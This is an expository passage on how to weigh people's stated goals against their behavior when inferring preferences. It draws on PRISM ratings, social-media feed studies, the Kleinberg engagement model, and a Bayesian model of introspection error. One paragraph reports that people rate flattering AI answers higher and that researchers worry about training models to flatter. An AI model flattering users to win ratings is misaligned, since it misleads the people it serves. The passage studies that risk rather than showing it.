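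Kirk and colleagues call the ratings "contextual preferences" rather than revealed preferences. The distinction is useful because a rating is also something a person says. PRISM compares what people say about AI in general with what they say about an answer in front of them, so it does not directly compare their words with their behavior.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analyzed 29,347 of these rated answers from 1,396 people. In the first part of their study, the standard of accuracy is whether people who give an attribute high priority also reward it more in their ratings. To apply it, the researchers needed to measure how factual, safe or creative each answer was, and they did so in three ways:

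- by features of the text, such as counting numbers and capitalized words as a sign of factual content, or phrases like "be careful" as a sign of safety
- by a mix of 12 text features, weighted by how well they predicted people's perceptions of the attribute
- by how other participants had perceived the model that wrote the answer

The table shows how many more rating points people awarded for an attribute when the priority they had given it relative to the others was one standard deviation higher.

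| Measure of the attribute | Additional reward in rating points |
|---|---|
| Text features | 0.00 |
| Weighted mix of features | 0.33 |
| Other people's perceptions | 0.85 |

By the third measure, people did reward what they had said was important, though someone who saw only the first row might conclude that people have no idea what they value in an answer. A general liking for better models doesn't alone explain this result, because the average effect disappeared when Chen and colleagues paired each priority with other people's perceptions of the wrong attribute.

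### How a mismatch of measures imitates poor self-knowledge

Suppose two people, Ana and Ben, rate answers partly by how factual they seem. Ana gives 8 more points to an answer that seems one standard deviation more factual, and Ben gives 2 more. Both describe their priorities perfectly. A researcher who can't observe how factual an answer seems to them counts numbers and capitalized words instead. If nothing else about the answers interferes, the weight the researcher finds on this count is:

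apparent weight = *r* × true weight

Here *r* is the correlation between the count and how factual the answers seem. In PRISM, it was about 0.02, so Ana's weight of 8 appears as 0.16 and Ben's 2 as 0.04. The real difference of 6 points shrinks to 0.12, which would be almost impossible to detect. The researcher would find no relation between what Ana and Ben say and what they reward, even though both know themselves perfectly.

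Collecting more ratings would reduce the estimation noise in studies with too few choices, but it would not solve this problem. The researcher would only learn more precisely how little Ana and Ben care about capital letters.

The true correlation may be somewhat higher than 0.02, because people rated only the answer they had picked and mostly rated it near the top of the scale, which tends to weaken correlations. The third measure is closer to what people meant, but it also averages many people's opinions, which removes noise. Chen and colleagues therefore don't claim that a mismatch of measures explains the whole difference. Even by the third measure, stated priorities had a modest effect compared with length, which added 5.56 points per standard deviation.

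The best measure may also change with the situation. Response length mattered more when people had written long messages or asked about controversial subjects. A person can consistently want a short answer about train times and a long one about abortion, so a single length setting would misrepresent what she wants in one of the two cases.

### Abstract priorities and concrete requests

The PRISM survey didn't ask about length, but some people mentioned it when commenting on their conversations. Chen and colleagues found that people who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings, and those who had asked for longer ones gave it more. This held even when the researchers used only comments from earlier conversations, so people weren't simply describing the ratings they had just given. The relative importance people assigned to factuality, creativity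 and the other surveyed attributes did not predict how much weight they gave to length.

This is good evidence that concrete requests are informative, though the researchers used a crude method to find them, with rules that looked for phrases such as "too long". An independent reader agreed with about three quarters of the requests the rules found, but estimated that the rules missed around four fifths of the requests people made. Requests also showed no clear relation to the ratings of the conversations they appeared in.

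An assistant has to interpret requests for longer or shorter answers in context. Kirk and colleagues told the models to keep their answers to 50 words or fewer, and people asked for longer answers more often than shorter ones. Someone who asked for "more detail" under that limit may find an eight-paragraph answer exhausting.

People may also think of different concerns when asked about AI in general than when choosing between two answers. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) compared how often themes appeared in PRISM's survey responses and in the reasons annotators in another dataset gave for preferring particular answers. Tone came up in 25.5% of the survey responses but 3.6% of the reasons, and fairness in 11.5% of the responses but 0.7% of the reasons. Directness was more common in the reasons (14.2%) than in the survey responses (8.3%). The comparison counts keywords and involves different people,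 so it does not show that any individual was inconsistent. A person can sincerely want AI to be fair and have no reason to mention fairness when comparing two recipes.

"I want to be able to write Spanish myself" is also abstract and doesn't settle whether the assistant should correct the learner's verbs, explain her mistakes or leave her alone until she has finished. The assistant could ask, "Should I correct this sentence or only mark where the mistake is?" If she wants the correction, the assistant has learned how she wants help with that one sentence, and it shouldn't treat her answer as evidence that she has given up learning.

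### What personal information adds

Chen and colleagues also used the prediction standard. They tested how often a model could tell which of two answers a person would rate higher, using conversations left out of the fitting. A model that treated everyone alike was right in 65.8% of pairs. The researchers then added different kinds of personal information:

| Information added | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
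|---|---|
| Stated priorities, depending on the method | −0.23 to 0.02 |
| Weights fitted to the person's other ratings | −0.02 |
| The person's liking for particular models | 0.13 |
| Comments on length and formatting | 0.13 |
| Demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 |

The largest gain, 0.13 points, means ordering about one more pair correctly in every 770. The researchers gained 1.11 points by replacing the general model with a better one that used no personal information. Stated priorities were nearly useless for prediction, and the person's own past ratings were hardly any better.

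People may still want different things, and Chen and colleagues found signs of lasting differences, especially in how much people care about length. But half of the participants had six conversations or fewer, too few to estimate one person's weights well. Weights estimated from one half of a person's conversations barely correlated with those from the other half. The reasons people gave for their choices were much more consistent, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.76.

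Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, invited 530 of the original participants back after two years to talk to four models without knowing which was which. On a 100-point scale, people rated a model trained on everyone's earlier ratings 4.33 points higher than a generic model. They rated a model that had also learned from their own ratings 5.78 points higher than the generic one, so personal training added about 1.5 points.

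A fourth model, which received a written description of the user, scored 3.61 points lower than the generic one. The experiment is a poor test of whether people can say what they want, because some of the descriptions contained only demographic facts and others combined the person's stated preferences with her past ratings. The model also gave shorter answers, which accounts for much of the difference in score.

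A study by Kirk and colleagues provides some evidence that people stand by what they say. When participants saw the preferences they had written two years earlier, 92% agreed that the statement still reflected what they wanted. Agreeing with an old statement is easier than producing the same one again, and almost half of the participants edited theirs when offered the chance, but the edits were mostly small.

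In Kirk and colleagues' study, behavioral signals were poor substitutes for asking people which model they preferred. The study recorded which model people wrote to first and how much they wrote to each. The favorites inferred from these signals matched people's explicit judgments only about 30–39% of the time, compared with 25% for random picks among four models. Explicit ratings have problems too, because people rated more flattering answers higher, even after the researchers accounted for length. The researchers worry about the long-term effects of training models to flatter. People still preferred being asked, and on a 100-point scale they gave methods that use their explicit judgments an average acceptability of 74, compared with 53 for methods that infer their preferences passively.

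A person's past choices can be a very good guide to their preferences when there are enough of them. In *LiteraryTaste*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) had 60 readers each choose between 100 pairs of short literary passages. Models trained on 90 of a reader's choices predicted the reader's other choices with 75.8% accuracy, and models trained on only 15 reached about 70%. Readers' answers to a survey about their tastes added little to the accuracy.

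But the survey asked about reading habits, favorite genres and the importance of qualities such as a gripping plot and rich characters, while the passages were only 150 words long. A reader who loves intricate plots has little chance to show it at that length, so her choices could easily seem unrelated to her stated taste. Chung and colleagues were right to train on choices if they wanted to predict reactions to short passages. Her survey answers might be more useful for recommending a novel, but the researchers did not test this.

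### Telling the three problems apart

A gap between words and choices can have more than one cause, and the remedies can help to identify them:

| Cause of the gap | What should reduce it |
|---|---|
| Poor measurement | Asking about the same thing the choices involve, and measuring it as the person perceives it |
| Poor wording | Letting the person choose among descriptions, correct one, or point to examples |
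| Poor introspection | Showing the person a record of her own choices |

Poor introspection is the hardest of the three explanations to establish, because researchers must first rule out the other two and collect enough choices to know what the person prefers. None of the three main studies does all of this. The lottery experiment comes closest, since people described the same kind of choice that the agent had to predict. But without a recognition test, it can't distinguish people who didn't know their preferences from people who couldn't describe them. The email study is weaker evidence because its two questions differed. In PRISM, a better measure removed part of what looked like poor introspection.

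An assistant can try the same remedies in conversation. Suppose the Spanish learner asks for "natural" Spanish but keeps choosing the more formal of two versions. The assistant can ask which version sounds more natural to her. If she picks the formal one, the assistant misunderstood what she meant by "natural". If she picks the less formal one, it can ask whether she wants Spanish that is natural but formal enough for her boss. If she says that's what she meant, she knew what she wanted but hadn't found the words for it.

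If she also rejects that description, the assistant can show her the last ten versions she chose. She may be surprised to find that she prefers formal Spanish, which would mean she was wrong about the style she likes in an email. That mistake would not be evidence that she is wrong about wanting to learn to write one.

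## Evidence from recommendation feeds

Social media platforms have been learning from behavior for years, on a far larger scale than any of the experiments so far. A platform's recommender system predicts how each user will respond to the available posts or videos and puts the most promising ones at the top of her feed. The industry calls these responses engagement. In April 2023, Twitter's system predicted ten kinds of engagement, including reposting, replying and spending at least two minutes on a tweet (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*).

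In 2025 and 2026, several companies reported better results after adding survey answers or users' instructions to their rankings. Ranking by engagement is based on the assumption that people engage with what they want to see. If that were always true, platforms with so many recorded choices would gain little by asking users.

### What a click records

A click records that someone clicked on an item where it appeared, and viewing time records how long the item stayed on her screen. She may have wanted to see it, or it may have been at the top, started playing by itself, or made her briefly curious. She may not know which, just as the stocking shoppers didn't notice that position affected their choices. Behavior therefore has hidden causes too, and a platform that treats every click as a preference can be wrong about why people clicked.

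The recommendations shown next to a video are one such cause. *WatchLens* (2026) describes a user study in which researchers changed only the recommendations people saw while watching, and kept the home feed, the supply of videos and the page design the same. People shown a mix of categories returned to the home feed more often than people shown more videos like the current one. Someone with only the second group's logs might conclude that these people were especially interested in one subject.

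Users can sometimes correct such inferences. Instagram shows people a list of interests it has inferred from their activity, and *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) reports how 393 users rated 7,261 of these interests. They rated about 88.5% as accurate. Of the interests they rejected, 41% reflected content they had viewed without being interested in it, and 29% reflected interests they no longer had. Content viewed without interest therefore accounted for only about 5% of all the interests rated. However, these ratings may overstate the system's accuracy, because Instagram displays only the interests it ranks highest and it is easy to agree with a label like "cooking".

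People also engage with things they object to. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared the stated values of 715 American X (formerly Twitter) users with the values expressed in their feeds. Posts from accounts people followed tended to match their values (an average correlation of 0.30), but the posts that X's algorithm promoted tended not to (−0.15). People's likes and reposts matched their values fairly well (0.22 to 0.41), but their replies hardly did (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans). Twitter's published code from 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so users who replied to posts they disagreed with could be shown more of them.

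Epstein and colleagues present this loop as a possible explanation that still needs a causal test. Replies made up only 6.8% of the 961 engagement events they recorded, so the figures for replies probably rest on about 65 events. Broad values are also a loose standard for judging a feed, because someone who values caring above all may still want to read about football, and some people enjoy arguing.

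A recommender can also help create the behavior it learns from. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a field experiment in which a platform temporarily promoted one category of content. The system learned from users' responses to the promoted videos and kept changing their feeds after the promotion ended. The promotion may have uncovered an interest that the old feed had neglected, or people may have watched because the feed showed them the videos.

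### How engagement can rise while benefit falls

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show mathematically how a platform whose only aim is to help its users could still harm them by maximizing engagement. They compare the platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it, when the guest was hoping the host would take it away.

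In their model, two parts of a person take turns deciding whether she watches another video. The reflective part weighs the value of watching against the value of doing something else. The impulsive part reacts only to the current video, and when that video appeals to it, she goes on to the next one before the reflective part can intervene. A visit therefore has two phases:

1. While she is still interested, each video has an average value *v* to her and costs her *W*, the value of what she could be doing instead. After each video, she remains interested with probability *q*, so this phase lasts 1/(1 − *q*) videos on average.
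2. Once she has had enough, further videos are worth nothing to her but still cost *W* each. Impulse carries her on to another one with probability *p* each time, which adds *p*/(1 − *p*) videos on average.

Her expected benefit from a visit is then:

(*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

The expected length of the visit is:

1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

A higher *p* makes the visit longer but reduces the benefit. Suppose *v* is 2 and *W* is 1:

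| Feed | *q* | *p* | Videos watched | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Holds her interest longer | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Harder to stop watching | 0.80 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| Harder still to stop watching | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

The second and third feeds both raise her viewing from five videos to eight, so a platform that measures only the length of visits would rate them equally. In the last row, a visit would leave her worse off, so she stays away. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that this is why some heavy users suddenly delete their accounts.

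The result depends on two assumptions: that impulse sometimes decides, and that only the reflective part's preferences count as what the person really wants. If *p* were always zero, a feed that kept her watching longer by holding her interest would also benefit her more. Someone who thinks the pleasure of one more video counts for something would see less harm in the third feed. Tempting content is also not always harmful in the model. In another example, content becomes more tempting and more valuable together, and up to a point both engagement and benefit rise. We can't tell from the model which of these cases describes a real platform. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people who stopped using social media were no less happy, and sometimes happier, which suggests that the harmful case is at least realistic.

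In the model, a person only needs a good estimate of whether a visit is worth it overall. She does not need to know *p* or *q*, or why she keeps watching. Her decision to come back is therefore better evidence of benefit than the length of her visit, though it shows only that she expects some benefit. Real people may also come back out of habit.

### What Twitter users said about their feeds

Researchers need a measure other than engagement to find out whether engagement and benefit diverge on a real platform, so Milli and colleagues surveyed users. In February 2023, 806 American Twitter users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order and said for each tweet whether they wanted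 to see tweets like it.

According to Twitter's own experiments, people spend more time on the platform with the algorithm than with a chronological feed. But study participants rated the algorithm's tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher overall than those in the chronological feed, and they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. The algorithm also chose tweets that were angrier (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostile to the other political side (by 0.24), and participants felt worse about that side after reading its political choices.

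Engagement was still useful evidence, since the algorithm's choices did no worse overall than the latest tweets from accounts people had chosen to follow. But beating a list sorted by time should be easy for a system with so much data.

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets they had rated highest out of the roughly twenty collected. People were bound to like these tweets better, but the feed also contained less anger, sadness, anxiety and partisanship, and more happiness, than the algorithm's feed.

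As a side effect, the feed contained fewer tweets from the other political side, which accounted for almost all of the drop in partisanship. Hostility toward the reader's own side fell, but hostility toward the other side stayed about the same. People may have accurately reported what they wanted to see, which in politics was often agreement. What people say they want can therefore be good evidence of their preferences, but giving it to them can still have effects that they or others would regret.

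This last comparison was exploratory and drew on a small pool of tweets. About half of them came from the engagement algorithm, so there may have been few polite tweets from the other side to choose from. When the researchers broke ties between equally rated tweets by avoiding hostile ones, they greatly reduced hostility toward the other side without showing people more tweets from their own. The study also covers a single moment, so it can't show whether people would be happier after a month with the third feed.

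### Adding survey answers to the ranking

Platforms can run such tests over longer periods and with far more people. Facebook asks a random sample of users to rate, from 1 to 5, how well the video they have just seen matches their interests. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports that when the company's earlier rules identified a video as a true interest, they were right 48.3% of the time, judged by these ratings. A model trained on the ratings raised this to 63.2%, so more than a third of the videos it identified as true interests were still wrong.

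Few people answer surveys, so the model learns to predict how everyone else would have answered. It is trained on the survey answers and takes the main system's predictions of people's behavior as input. Using answers and behavior together in this way is more useful than choosing between them. In a randomized test with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and engagement rose by 5.2%. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) likewise reports that both satisfaction and viewing time rose in a week-long test on a short-video platform.

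The wording of a survey question makes a large difference to how well the answers predict behavior. *Retentive Relevance*, a paper from Meta by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, compared three questions as predictors of who would return to watch videos the next day. Each question had about 59,000 to 76,000 answers from 18 countries. A model that used people's past and same-day activity was right 78% of the time. Adding their answers about whether a video was worth their time, or matched their interests, made no significant difference. But adding answers about how likely they were to return for similar posts raised accuracy to 83%.

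People evidently knew something about their own next day that the behavioral record did not contain. Their answers met the prediction standard but not the endorsement standard, because someone who can't stay away from an app she regrets using should also answer "very likely". Asking whether a video was worth her time sounds less useful to a company that wants people to return, but the answer is closer to what she would stand by.

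### Telling a feed what to show

Some tools let people say what they want to see next, rather than only judge what they have already seen, as surveys do. In *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (February 2026), Meta announced that users of its app Threads could ask in writing to see more or less of a topic temporarily, but it reported no measured effects. *Interactive Recommendation Agent with Active User Commands* (2025) reports improvements from written commands in a three-month test on the home page of a large Asian online store.

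*Shape Your Feed* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta system that accepts typed, spoken and tapped feedback. A tap on "Show less" is ambiguous because the person may dislike the topic, the author or the tone, so the system uses a language model to suggest specific reasons for her to choose from. The randomized test ran for several months with adults in the United States and Canada. It covered only these tapped suggestions, so it is not evidence about free text.

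Letting people express themselves improved their feeds only when the system acted on what they said. With the full system, people dismissed and disliked fewer posts. When the researchers added only the suggestions and did not use the answers to change the ranking, people tapped more, but the dismissal and dislike rates did not fall significantly.

| Source | What users provided | Main changes in the randomized test |
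|---|---|---|
| Meta | How well a video matched their interests | High ratings +5.4%, low ratings −6.84%, engagement +5.2% |
| Bakhshi and colleagues | How likely they were to return for similar posts | Sessions per user +0.03%, "not interested" feedback −2.6% |
| Xu and colleagues | A tapped reason for their feedback | Dislikes −2.74%, dismissals −1.70%, viewing in new areas of interest +0.16% |

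On Instagram, people can also add interests to the list the system has inferred. Guo and colleagues found that people liked 11.55% of the recommended videos that matched an interest they had declared, compared with 9.90% of their other recommendations. But they also skipped the matching videos slightly more often and spent 10% less time on each. Declared interests look like a better guide than the system's usual choices if judged by likes but a worse one if judged by viewing time, so an instruction to "trust behavior" would not settle which guide to follow.

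This comparison was not randomized. The matching videos may have been shorter, or the system may have been worse at choosing good videos on a subject new to it. A woman who adds painting to her list may also want to become someone who watches videos about painting, but still find them harder to watch than reality TV.

These companies all reported on their own products and chose which outcomes to publish. They mostly gave percentage changes without the underlying rates, and they have less reason to publicize a test in which asking users made things worse. Meta also judged its Reels model partly by the same survey it had trained the model to predict. Most of the companies count engagement or return visits as success, so they might never have published a change that made people happier but led them to leave sooner. The independent study of Twitter is therefore important support for the claim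 that users' evaluations contain information their engagement doesn't, though it did not test a working product.

### Evaluations without explanations

None of these studies tested whether people know why they click. A user can say that a video was a poor match for her interests without knowing that she watched it because it started automatically. The Instagram users who said they had viewed something without being interested were well placed to judge that they didn't care about the subject. But they were also claiming that they had viewed it for some other reason, and that causal claim could be as mistaken as the shoppers' explanations.

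Platforms ask users what they think of a video, but they test whether autoplay or a new layout makes people watch more by randomly assigning it to some users and comparing how much each group watches.

The learner's assistant could do the same on a small scale by occasionally asking after an email, "Was a full draft what you wanted here?" If she says no about several drafts that she sent anyway, it should stop treating every accepted draft as evidence that she wants more of them.

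## From errors of introspection to a weight in goal inference

The learner says she wants to write Spanish herself, but she has accepted eight drafts out of ten. To decide how much each fact should count, an assistant can use Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence. Let *g* be a possible goal, *u* what she has said (her utterance), and *a* her actions. Then:

P(*g* | *u*, *a*) ∝ P(*g*) × P(*u* | *g*) × P(*a* | *g*)

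The left side is the probability that *g* is her goal, given her words and actions. The right side multiplies the probability of *g* beforehand by the probability of her words if *g* were her goal and the probability of her actions if *g* were her goal. The sign ∝ means the assistant calculates this product for every possible goal and then scales the results to add up to 1. This form of the rule assumes that her words and actions are independent once the goal is fixed, which is false if she decided what to say by looking back at what she had done.

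### Adding imperfect self-knowledge

Errors of introspection affect P(*u* | *g*). If people always knew and stated their goals, one sentence from her would settle the matter. A simple way to allow for error is to suppose that her statement expresses her actual goal with probability *r*. Otherwise it comes from another source, such as a theory she shares with other people or a flattering image of herself. If that source produces the statement *u* with probability *q*(*u*), then:

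P(*u* | *g*) = *r* · 1[*u* = *g*] + (1 − *r*) · *q*(*u*)

The term 1[*u* = *g*] is 1 if the statement matches the goal and 0 if it doesn't. *r* differs from accuracy because a statement that comes from her self-image can still happen to be true.

Suppose she wants either to learn or just to have finished text, that both were equally likely beforehand, and that *q* is 0.5 for each statement. If *r* is 0.5, the probability that she says "I want to learn" is:

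- 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 if she wants to learn
- 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 if she wants finished text

The likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than the other, is 0.75/0.25 = 3. If *r* is only 0.2, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, and the ratio is 1.5.

For her actions, suppose she accepts a draft 60% of the time if she wants to learn, because she is often tired or rushed, and 80% of the time if she wants finished text. Each acceptance then has a ratio of 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, and each refusal has a ratio of 0.4/0.2 = 2. For eight acceptances and two refusals:

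0.75⁸ × 2² ≈ 0.100 × 4 ≈ 0.40

The even starting odds are 1, so the odds that she wants to learn are:

- 1 × 3 × 0.40 = 1.20 if *r* is 0.5, which is a probability of 1.20/2.20 ≈ 0.55
- 1 × 1.5 × 0.40 = 0.60 if *r* is 0.2, which is a probability of 0.60/1.60 ≈ 0.38

Her statement and her ten choices offset each other when *r* is about 0.43. Below that, her choices count for more, but her statement still raises the probability that she wants to learn. Ignoring it would be justified only if *r* were zero, and evidence that people often misjudge themselves doesn't show that it is.

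The ratio also depends on *q*. People admire language learners, so suppose her self-image would produce "I want to learn" 80% of the time and "I just want this sent" 20% of the time. With *r* still at 0.5, the first statement has a ratio of 0.9/0.4 = 2.25 in favor of learning, and the second has a ratio of 0.6/0.1 = 6 in favor of finished text.

### Ten choices with one cause

Multiplying the ten ratios together treats her ten choices as independent evidence. If she made them all on the same screen, with a finished draft already on it, they may largely repeat one another. Suppose they provide only a quarter as much evidence as ten independent choices would. The assistant then takes the fourth root of the combined ratio, which is 0.40^¼ ≈ 0.80. With *r* at 0.5, the odds are 3 × 0.80 ≈ 2.39, and the probability that she wants to learn is 2.39/3.39 ≈ 0.70.

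| | Ten independent choices | Ten choices counted at a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| *r* = 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| *r* = 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.54 |

In this example, allowing for the common cause makes about as much difference as raising *r* from 0.2 to 0.5.

A quarter is not an extreme discount. Survey statisticians estimate how many independent observations *n* correlated ones are worth with the formula *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between any two of them. With ten choices and a correlation of one third, this gives 10/4 = 2.5. A hundred such choices would be worth 2.9, and the total would never exceed three, however many choices there were. The formula was designed for averages, so it is only a rough guide here, but allowing for the correlation makes a very large difference. If the learner accepted 80 drafts out of 100, an assistant that treated the choices as independent would put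 the probability that she wants to learn at about one in three thousand. One that allowed for the correlation would still put it at about 0.70.

Repetition is easy to mistake for strong evidence of a preference. *Latent Preference Modeling for Multi-Session Personalized Tool Calling* (2026) includes a basic prompt that tells a language model to assume that a user prefers a value she has often chosen. *Deep Personalization* (2026) describes a desktop assistant that learns from what its user does. By contrast, the paper's final prompt tells the model not to treat a recurring application or task as a preference, and to keep important exceptions. But one of the preferences in the prompt's examples is for AI-generated drafts to review and edit, and such an assistant might wrongly conclude that the learner has this preference.

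### When a wrong explanation should lower *r*

The learner may be wrong that she took yesterday's draft because she was short of time. That mistake would cast doubt on her stated goal only if she inferred the goal from explanations like this one. If she said in January that she wanted to learn, yesterday's explanation played no part in that statement. If she says, "I keep taking drafts because I only care about getting these sent, so I suppose that's what I want," her statement about her goal is no more reliable than the explanation she based it on.

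In the model, let *d* be the probability that she derived her goal statement from an explanation of her behavior. Then:

*r* = (1 − *d*) × *r* for direct statements + *d* × *r* for derived statements

Suppose *r* is 0.6 for direct statements and 0.1 for derived ones. If *d* is 0.2, the overall *r* is 0.48 + 0.02 = 0.5. If *d* is 0.8, the overall *r* is 0.12 + 0.08 = 0.2. The same statement from the woman can therefore have a likelihood ratio of 3 or 1.5, depending on how she arrived at it.

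If people who explain their choices badly also turned out to be worse at knowing their goals, a wrong explanation would be some evidence that *r* is low even for direct statements of goals.

An assistant also needs different values of *r* for different kinds of question, since people report their plans much more accurately than the hidden causes of their choices. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes something similar for learning from choices. The usual model has one parameter for how reliably people choose the option they value more. The paper argues this parameter should vary with context and be lower where cognitive biases are likely to distort judgment.

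### Estimating *r* without treating behavior as the truth

A developer could estimate *r* by checking people's statements against their real goals, but nobody has a record of those goals. Checking the statements against behavior would assume that behavior always reflects people's real goals, which is the point in dispute.

Survey researchers have a similar problem with questions whose answers they can't verify. One of their methods is latent class analysis, which treats the truth as hidden and estimates the errors in several imperfect measures from how often they agree. *Measurement error evaluation of self‐reported drug use* (Biemer and Wiesen, 2002) applied it to a US survey on drug abuse, using three indicators of whether someone had used marijuana in the past year: when the person last used it, how often they had used it, and a composite of answers to related questions. The composite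 often disagreed with the other two. The analysis attributed this mainly to the composite wrongly counting people as users, rather than to users concealing their drug use in the direct questions.

The same approach could work for goals. Suppose developers have three measures for each of many people: an initial statement, an answer given after seeing their own record, and whether they mostly chose outlines or drafts during a month when both were equally easy to choose. Each measure points to learning or to finished text. If *q* is 0.5 and the measures err independently, let *E* be twice the rate at which two measures agree, minus 1. This equals the product of their two values of *r*, so three measures are enough to find each one:

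*r*₁ = √(*E*₁₂ × *E*₁₃ / *E*₂₃)

If the initial statement agrees with the later answer 70% of the time and with behavior 60% of the time, and the later answer agrees with behavior 66% of the time, the values of *E* are 0.40, 0.20 and 0.32. For the initial statement:

*r*₁ = √(0.40 × 0.20 / 0.32) = 0.5

The same method gives 0.8 for the later answer and 0.4 for behavior. A developer who treated behavior as the truth would conclude from the 60% agreement alone that *r* was 2 × 0.60 − 1 = 0.2. The developer would then be counting all the errors in the behavioral measure as errors of introspection, and the likelihood ratio of a statement would fall from 3 to 1.5.

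Kreuter, Yan and Tourangeau (2008), in *Good item or bad—can latent class analysis tell?*, tested latent class analysis by asking University of Maryland graduates three questions about poor grades, one of them deliberately vague, and checking the answers against transcripts. The analysis correctly identified the worst question but was less successful at estimating the exact error rates. Yan, Kreuter and Tourangeau (2012), in *Evaluating survey questions*, found that different ways of judging questions often ranked them differently, although latent class analysis agreed considerably with expert ratings. Developers could probably use latent class analysis to learn which questions about goals work best, but shouldn't put much trust in a precise value of *r*.

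The main danger is that the measures share an error. *Estimating the Accuracy of Anal Cytology* put a medical test's sensitivity, the share of real cases it detects, at 0.74 using a latent class model that assumed independent errors, but at 0.47 after relaxing that assumption. With goals, the same self-image could influence both of a person's answers. If this raised agreement between the answers from 70% to 80% in the example, the estimate of *r* for the initial statement would rise from 0.5 to 0.61, though her self-knowledge was no better. Asking her the same question twice is therefore a poor test, because a false self-image can be very consistent. Measures that are likely to go wrong for different reasons would be better.

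When developers have only two measures, they could use Hui and Walter's method, which *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* describes. The method compares two groups, one of which has the condition more often, and assumes that each test has the same error rates in both. Developers could compare people who attend a language class with people who don't. But people who have paid for a class may also be more inclined to say they want to learn, so the assumption of equal error rates is doubtful.

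### Why behavior does not fix a goal

The calculation for the learner assumed that she would accept 60% of drafts if she wanted to learn and 80% if she wanted finished text. Her record alone could not have supplied those figures. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a general version of this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They divide a person into a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns what she wants into behavior and includes all her biases. Even if an observer knew exactly what she would do in every situation, any reward function could be paired with some planner that would produce that behavior.

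The proof takes one line. Whatever goal the observer has in mind, he can pair it with a planner that produces her actual behavior regardless of the goal. All of these would explain why the learner accepts drafts:

| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Finished text | Takes what serves her goal |
| To learn Spanish | Takes whatever is ready when she is busy |
| Nothing in particular | Follows a fixed habit |
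| To avoid finished text | Always takes what serves her goal worst |

The last two sound absurd, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that a preference for simple explanations doesn't rule them out. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Reversing both the goal and the planner adds almost nothing to that length, so describing someone as competently pursuing a goal is about as simple as describing them as incompetently pursuing its opposite. They also argue, without a formal proof, that a realistic explanation is more complicated than the absurd ones because it has to specify how strong each bias is. For example, it would have to account for why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

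So observers need assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly sensible behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. People make them about one another all the time, usually without noticing.

Later work has found similar limits in more specific settings. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models a choice between two options as:

log odds = default + attention × difference in value

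The default covers influences such as order and format. If the learner accepts 80% of drafts, the log odds of acceptance are about 1.39. She might prefer drafts by 1.39 with no pull from the default, or prefer writing by 1 with a pull of 2.39 toward the draft. Xing proves that choices alone can't distinguish between these explanations, no matter how many choices she makes. An even split is also ambiguous, because she may value the options equally or may not have looked closely enough to notice the difference.

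Response times can provide some of the missing information. Xing analyzed 31,854 choices in which 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest, so response times gave some information about the size of the difference that a single choice did not. An assistant could similarly check whether the learner read a draft before sending it. But judging angles differs from choosing how to write an email, and a quick acceptance may mean only that she was in a hurry.

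*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies people who misperceive how well their choices turn out. Suppose an assistant's drafts are good half the time, but a user mistakes 40% of the bad ones for good. To her, 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 70% seem good. In the model, she behaves exactly like an unbiased user whose drafts are good 70% of the time, so an observer who sees only her actions can't tell the two apart. Intervening can reveal confirmation bias, in which people discount bad results from something they already believe in. If the observer makes that option fail repeatedly, an unbiased person abandons it, while a biased person carries on. The test doesn't work for every kind of bias, and an assistant shouldn't deliberately write someone bad work emails to run it.

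Observing people in more than one situation helps if the observer already has a good model of how they choose. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a proof that, under such a model, two sufficiently different environments can be enough to determine a person's rewards up to a constant. So the assistant would learn more from seeing the learner with both drafts and outlines than with drafts alone. The assistant should be more cautious if she is still learning how to use it. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) shows that, without stronger assumptions, someone gradually learning to choose well may reveal only which action she prefers in each situation, not how much she prefers it.

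### What reports can add

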